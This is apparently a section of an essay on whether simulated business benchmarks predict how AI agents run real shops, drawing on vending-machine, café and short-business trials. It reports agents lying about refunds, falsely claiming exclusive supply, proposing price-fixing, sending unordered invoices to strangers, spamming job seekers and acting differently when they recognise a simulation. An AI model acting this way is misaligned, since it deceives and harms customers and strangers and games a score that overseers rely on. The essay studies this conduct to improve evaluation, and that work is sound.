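The effect a replay measures for a decision depends on the policy that plays on afterwards. A strong policy may recover from a bad decision so easily that the decision looks harmless, while a weak one may waste a good position. In Freeciv, the built-in players finished the games used to value each saved position, so a position that suited their style could receive a high value even if a language-model agent would play it badly.

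If the continuing policy is the failed agent itself, it will repeat its habits. An agent that accepts every attractive contract might fail in all 20 continuations from every week, including the first. The success rate is then zero throughout, so replay can't identify a decisive week. Replacing any one contract may not help, because the agent will soon accept another. The evaluator would have to change the rule the agent follows throughout the run, for example by requiring it to check each client's record before accepting, and then see whether the company survives.

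## What simulated results say about real deployments

A simulation has predictive validity if the agents that do well in it also do well in real use. For a simulated business, that requires four things:

- Effects take about as long to appear as they would in a real business.
- The same kinds of facts are hidden, and the agent can discover them in similar ways.
- Mistakes cost about as much, relative to what the agent has.
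- The agent makes the same choices in both settings.

A simulation needn't match the real deployment exactly if the evaluator only wants to rank agents. If simulated customers buy 20% too much of everything, every balance will be too high, but the order may stay the same. Leaving out a penalty distorts the ranking more, because it favours the agents that most exploit its absence.

### Why simulate at all

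Andon Labs runs each model through its simulated year five times. Five consecutive years in a real shop would take longer than the model stays in use, and five shops running at once would have different customers. A simulator can give every agent the same market and restart from any saved week.

Simulation lets agents fail without hurting anyone. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), an agent running a real vending machine held a "happy hour" and offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It took in $40 for orders that it estimated would cost about $493,000 to fill. The agent cancelled the orders after someone questioned the finances, but other customers might have insisted on receiving them.

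The strongest argument for simulation is that it allows many runs. Comparing two agents' bankruptcy rates can take dozens of runs of each, and few people would fund that many real companies to measure how often they fail.

### A shop in an office

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic tested an agent in a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase.

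Parts of the trial were staged. Anthropic reports that Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and that the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. But the customers were real, and the shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when it bought metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. After an employee questioned its discounts, the agent announced it would end discount codes but brought them back within days.

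The agent could have avoided the loss on the cubes just by checking their cost before quoting a price. Agents in YC-Bench made a similar mistake when they accepted contracts without checking whether their staff could finish on time. The resemblance is modest evidence that simulations can reproduce a weakness found in real deployments.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, displayed the purchase price of every item, and made the agent research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic considers that last change one of the most effective. It also added a second agent as chief executive, which approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

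The improvement can't be credited to better models alone, because Anthropic kept changing the setup. Its employees had also started to get tired of pressing the agent for discounts.

In the trial, much of the real shop's trouble came from its customers, whereas Vending-Bench 2 tests agents mainly with difficult suppliers. One employee persuaded the agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The agent ended up announcing that a human employee had won the job. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Andon Labs' founders, describes real humans as "out of distribution" for simulated agents, meaning unlike what those agents have encountered.

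Anthropic's employees weren't typical customers. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where people usually tried to fool the agents several times a day. Andon Labs accepts that this may make the trials less realistic. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

The penalties, though, were milder than in an ordinary business. Anthropic's agent could buy things only through a human, and a human reviewer stopped another agent's email asking MIT to license its algorithms. When people screen the riskiest actions, a trial shows what an agent would attempt but not how its business would do without that screening.

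### Shops open to the public

In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, and gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget and the goal of turning a profit. Luna hired the staff but forgot to schedule them for opening day, according to SFist (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Checking that prediction against the shop's accounts would be a real-world counterpart to the simulated cash forecasts in CEO-Bench.

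The company then opened a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, the agent also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It responded to spoilage, a delayed loss, but chose an unsuitable product.

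These shops can run long enough to test planning, since a lease commits the company to paying rent long after a bad first month. Press coverage so far has mostly been about memorable mistakes, which don't show how often an agent gets things wrong.

It is also hard to tell how much of the planning is the agent's own. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the shop's agent writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, but asks a board about broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties". An evaluator would need a record of the strategic questions, because long-range planning probably matters most there. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has also built in protections for the workers. This is right for the staff, but it may make the consequences of the agent's mistakes milder than they would be elsewhere.

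### Businesses that lasted one to three days

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company Bottleneck Labs describes its own small experiment. Seven agents, each built on a different model, received a computer, an email address and a bank account with $300. They had 72 hours to make as much money as they could.

The agents earned nothing from customers. Together they spent about $360 from their accounts, ran up about $2,800 in model fees, sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. When the agent built on Qwen 3.8 reached its email limits, it switched to sending invoices, because the payment company Stripe emails those itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. An agent built on Grok 4.5 sent unwanted emails to job seekers and issued another $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices.

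In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, one agent had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. It spent $99.50 on paid testers to raise the number of users, which went from 61 to 66. During the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, and just before the deadline it made the app free. (The headline gives a loss of $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50.)

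Some of the poor results came from problems with tools rather than bad planning. Websites blocked the agent as a bot, a service that issues payment cards was broken, and the browser used up the computer's memory and froze the agent for three hours.

Three-day trials reveal little about delayed consequences. After a month of its best CEO-Bench run, Claude Fable 5 still had much less cash than it started with. The first three days made up 0.6% of that run and would have shown only spending. Short trials also reveal little about the consequences of misconduct. Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen agent once complaints arrived, so nobody knows how they would have affected the business over the next few months.

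The prompts also called for results "now". An agent with one day left has little reason to protect its reputation, so its behavior doesn't show how it would run a company for years.

### When an agent recognises the simulation

An agent that knows its customers are simulated may treat them differently than it would treat real ones. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In another run, the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization".

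An agent that recognizes a simulation may behave worse because nobody can be hurt, in which case the results overstate how much misconduct to expect in real use. It may also behave better because it suspects a test, and then the results understate misconduct. Even if the agent remarks that it is in a simulation, its choice may not have depended on that, since it might have skipped the payment anyway.

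Misconduct occurred in Bottleneck Labs' trial even though the recipients were real. The Qwen agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action", much as Fable 5 described price-fixing in respectable terms. Anthropic's (2026) report on simulated misconduct across many models cites a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. These cases show that misconduct seen in simulations also occurs in real settings, but not that it is equally common in both.

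An agent may also behave differently in a simulation because its messages can go unanswered. In the original Vending-Bench, an agent that believed it had closed its business reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as cybercrime. According to Latent Space's interview, Andon Labs hadn't programmed a reply, and the agent's messages became more and more frantic. Something similar happened in a real deployment, so this failure isn't unique to the simulation. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to handle refunds, an agent serving as chief executive filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear" payment crisis.

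### Misconduct that raises the score

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell agents that only the final bank balance counts. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model set a record partly by lying to a customer about a refund and deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. According to Claude World, an unofficial summary of Andon Labs' findings, the agent credited "refund avoidance" with saving hundreds of dollars over the year. It also got a 40% price cut by falsely claiming to buy exclusively from one supplier.

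In a real business, unpaid refunds can lead to disputed card payments, bad reviews or legal action. If misconduct gains g, and there is a probability q that it later costs L, its expected value is

g − q × L

A simulator that leaves out the later cost sets L to zero. Suppose an agent keeps $300 in refunds it owes, with a 1% chance of a $50,000 penalty. The simulator would record a $300 gain, but in a real business the same conduct would lose $200 on average, and the penalty would ruin a company with $8,000 in the bank.

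This is a serious flaw in a test of foresight. Withholding the refunds brings a gain now and risks a later loss that the company might not survive. The test should penalise that kind of choice, but here it raises the final balance. A bad contract in YC-Bench involves the same trade-off, except that its deadline arrives within the run.

Misconduct doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in five competitive runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it finished behind both. In Andon Labs' internal simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

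In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but this does not show that honesty lowers earnings. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the harness had to condense its history more than twice as often. The information lost this way may explain some of the lower score.

Press reports on Claude Opus 5 mixed up two tests. According to TechFeed, the model averaged $11,182 when it ran a business alone and about $7,000 in a competitive round, which GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* attributes the $11,182 to breaking 11 agreements with rivals, but the model had rivals only in the competitive round. Some of the agreements were to fix prices, and customers are better off when a seller breaks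 one of those. A simulator with realistic legal costs would have to penalise agents for making such agreements.

An agent told to care only about its balance is arguably entitled to bluff, as a poker player does. Evaluators can test this by adding a sentence that requires lawful and honest conduct and checking whether the deception stops. They can also add the missing costs to the simulator, with card disputes arriving after a month and fines after six months. E-Commerce Bench already does part of this through customer returns and reputation.

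### Evidence that would settle the question

The accounts of these trials report no correlation between models' simulated scores and their real results. GPT-5.6 Sol made a large profit in Vending-Bench 2 and earned nothing in either of Bottleneck Labs' trials. This is a poor comparison because the simulated machine had a steady flow of customers for a year, while the real businesses had only a few days to find theirs.

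A direct study would test the same models in simulation and in real deployments, with the same harness and instructions. Each model would run several real shops for a year, in randomly assigned locations, and the researchers would record every human intervention. The study would need a fair number of models, because with only six, the rank correlation between simulated and real results would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With ten, about 0.65 would be enough.

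Differences between locations would also hide part of any relationship. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of simulation × reliability of real trial)

where reliability is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between the models. If the true correlation were 0.8, with reliabilities of 0.9 for the simulation and 0.4 for the shops, the study would find only 0.48. Giving each model more shops would raise the second reliability.

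Smaller studies could test the simulated environment and the agent separately. To test the environment, researchers could enter a real shop's past prices and stock into the simulator and compare its predicted sales, returns and delays with what happened. To test the agent, they could present the same refund request in a real shop and a simulated one and count how often the agent grants it. Detecting a difference between refund rates of 50% and 70% would take about 90 requests in each setting. Running the simulated requests both with and without obvious signs of a simulation would show whether recognizing the simulation changes the agent's decision.

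Bankruptcy is harder to validate, because the owners of real trials usually step in before it happens. They could agree in advance not to rescue a business that risks only a few hundred dollars of their own money, while still blocking anything that would harm customers or strangers.
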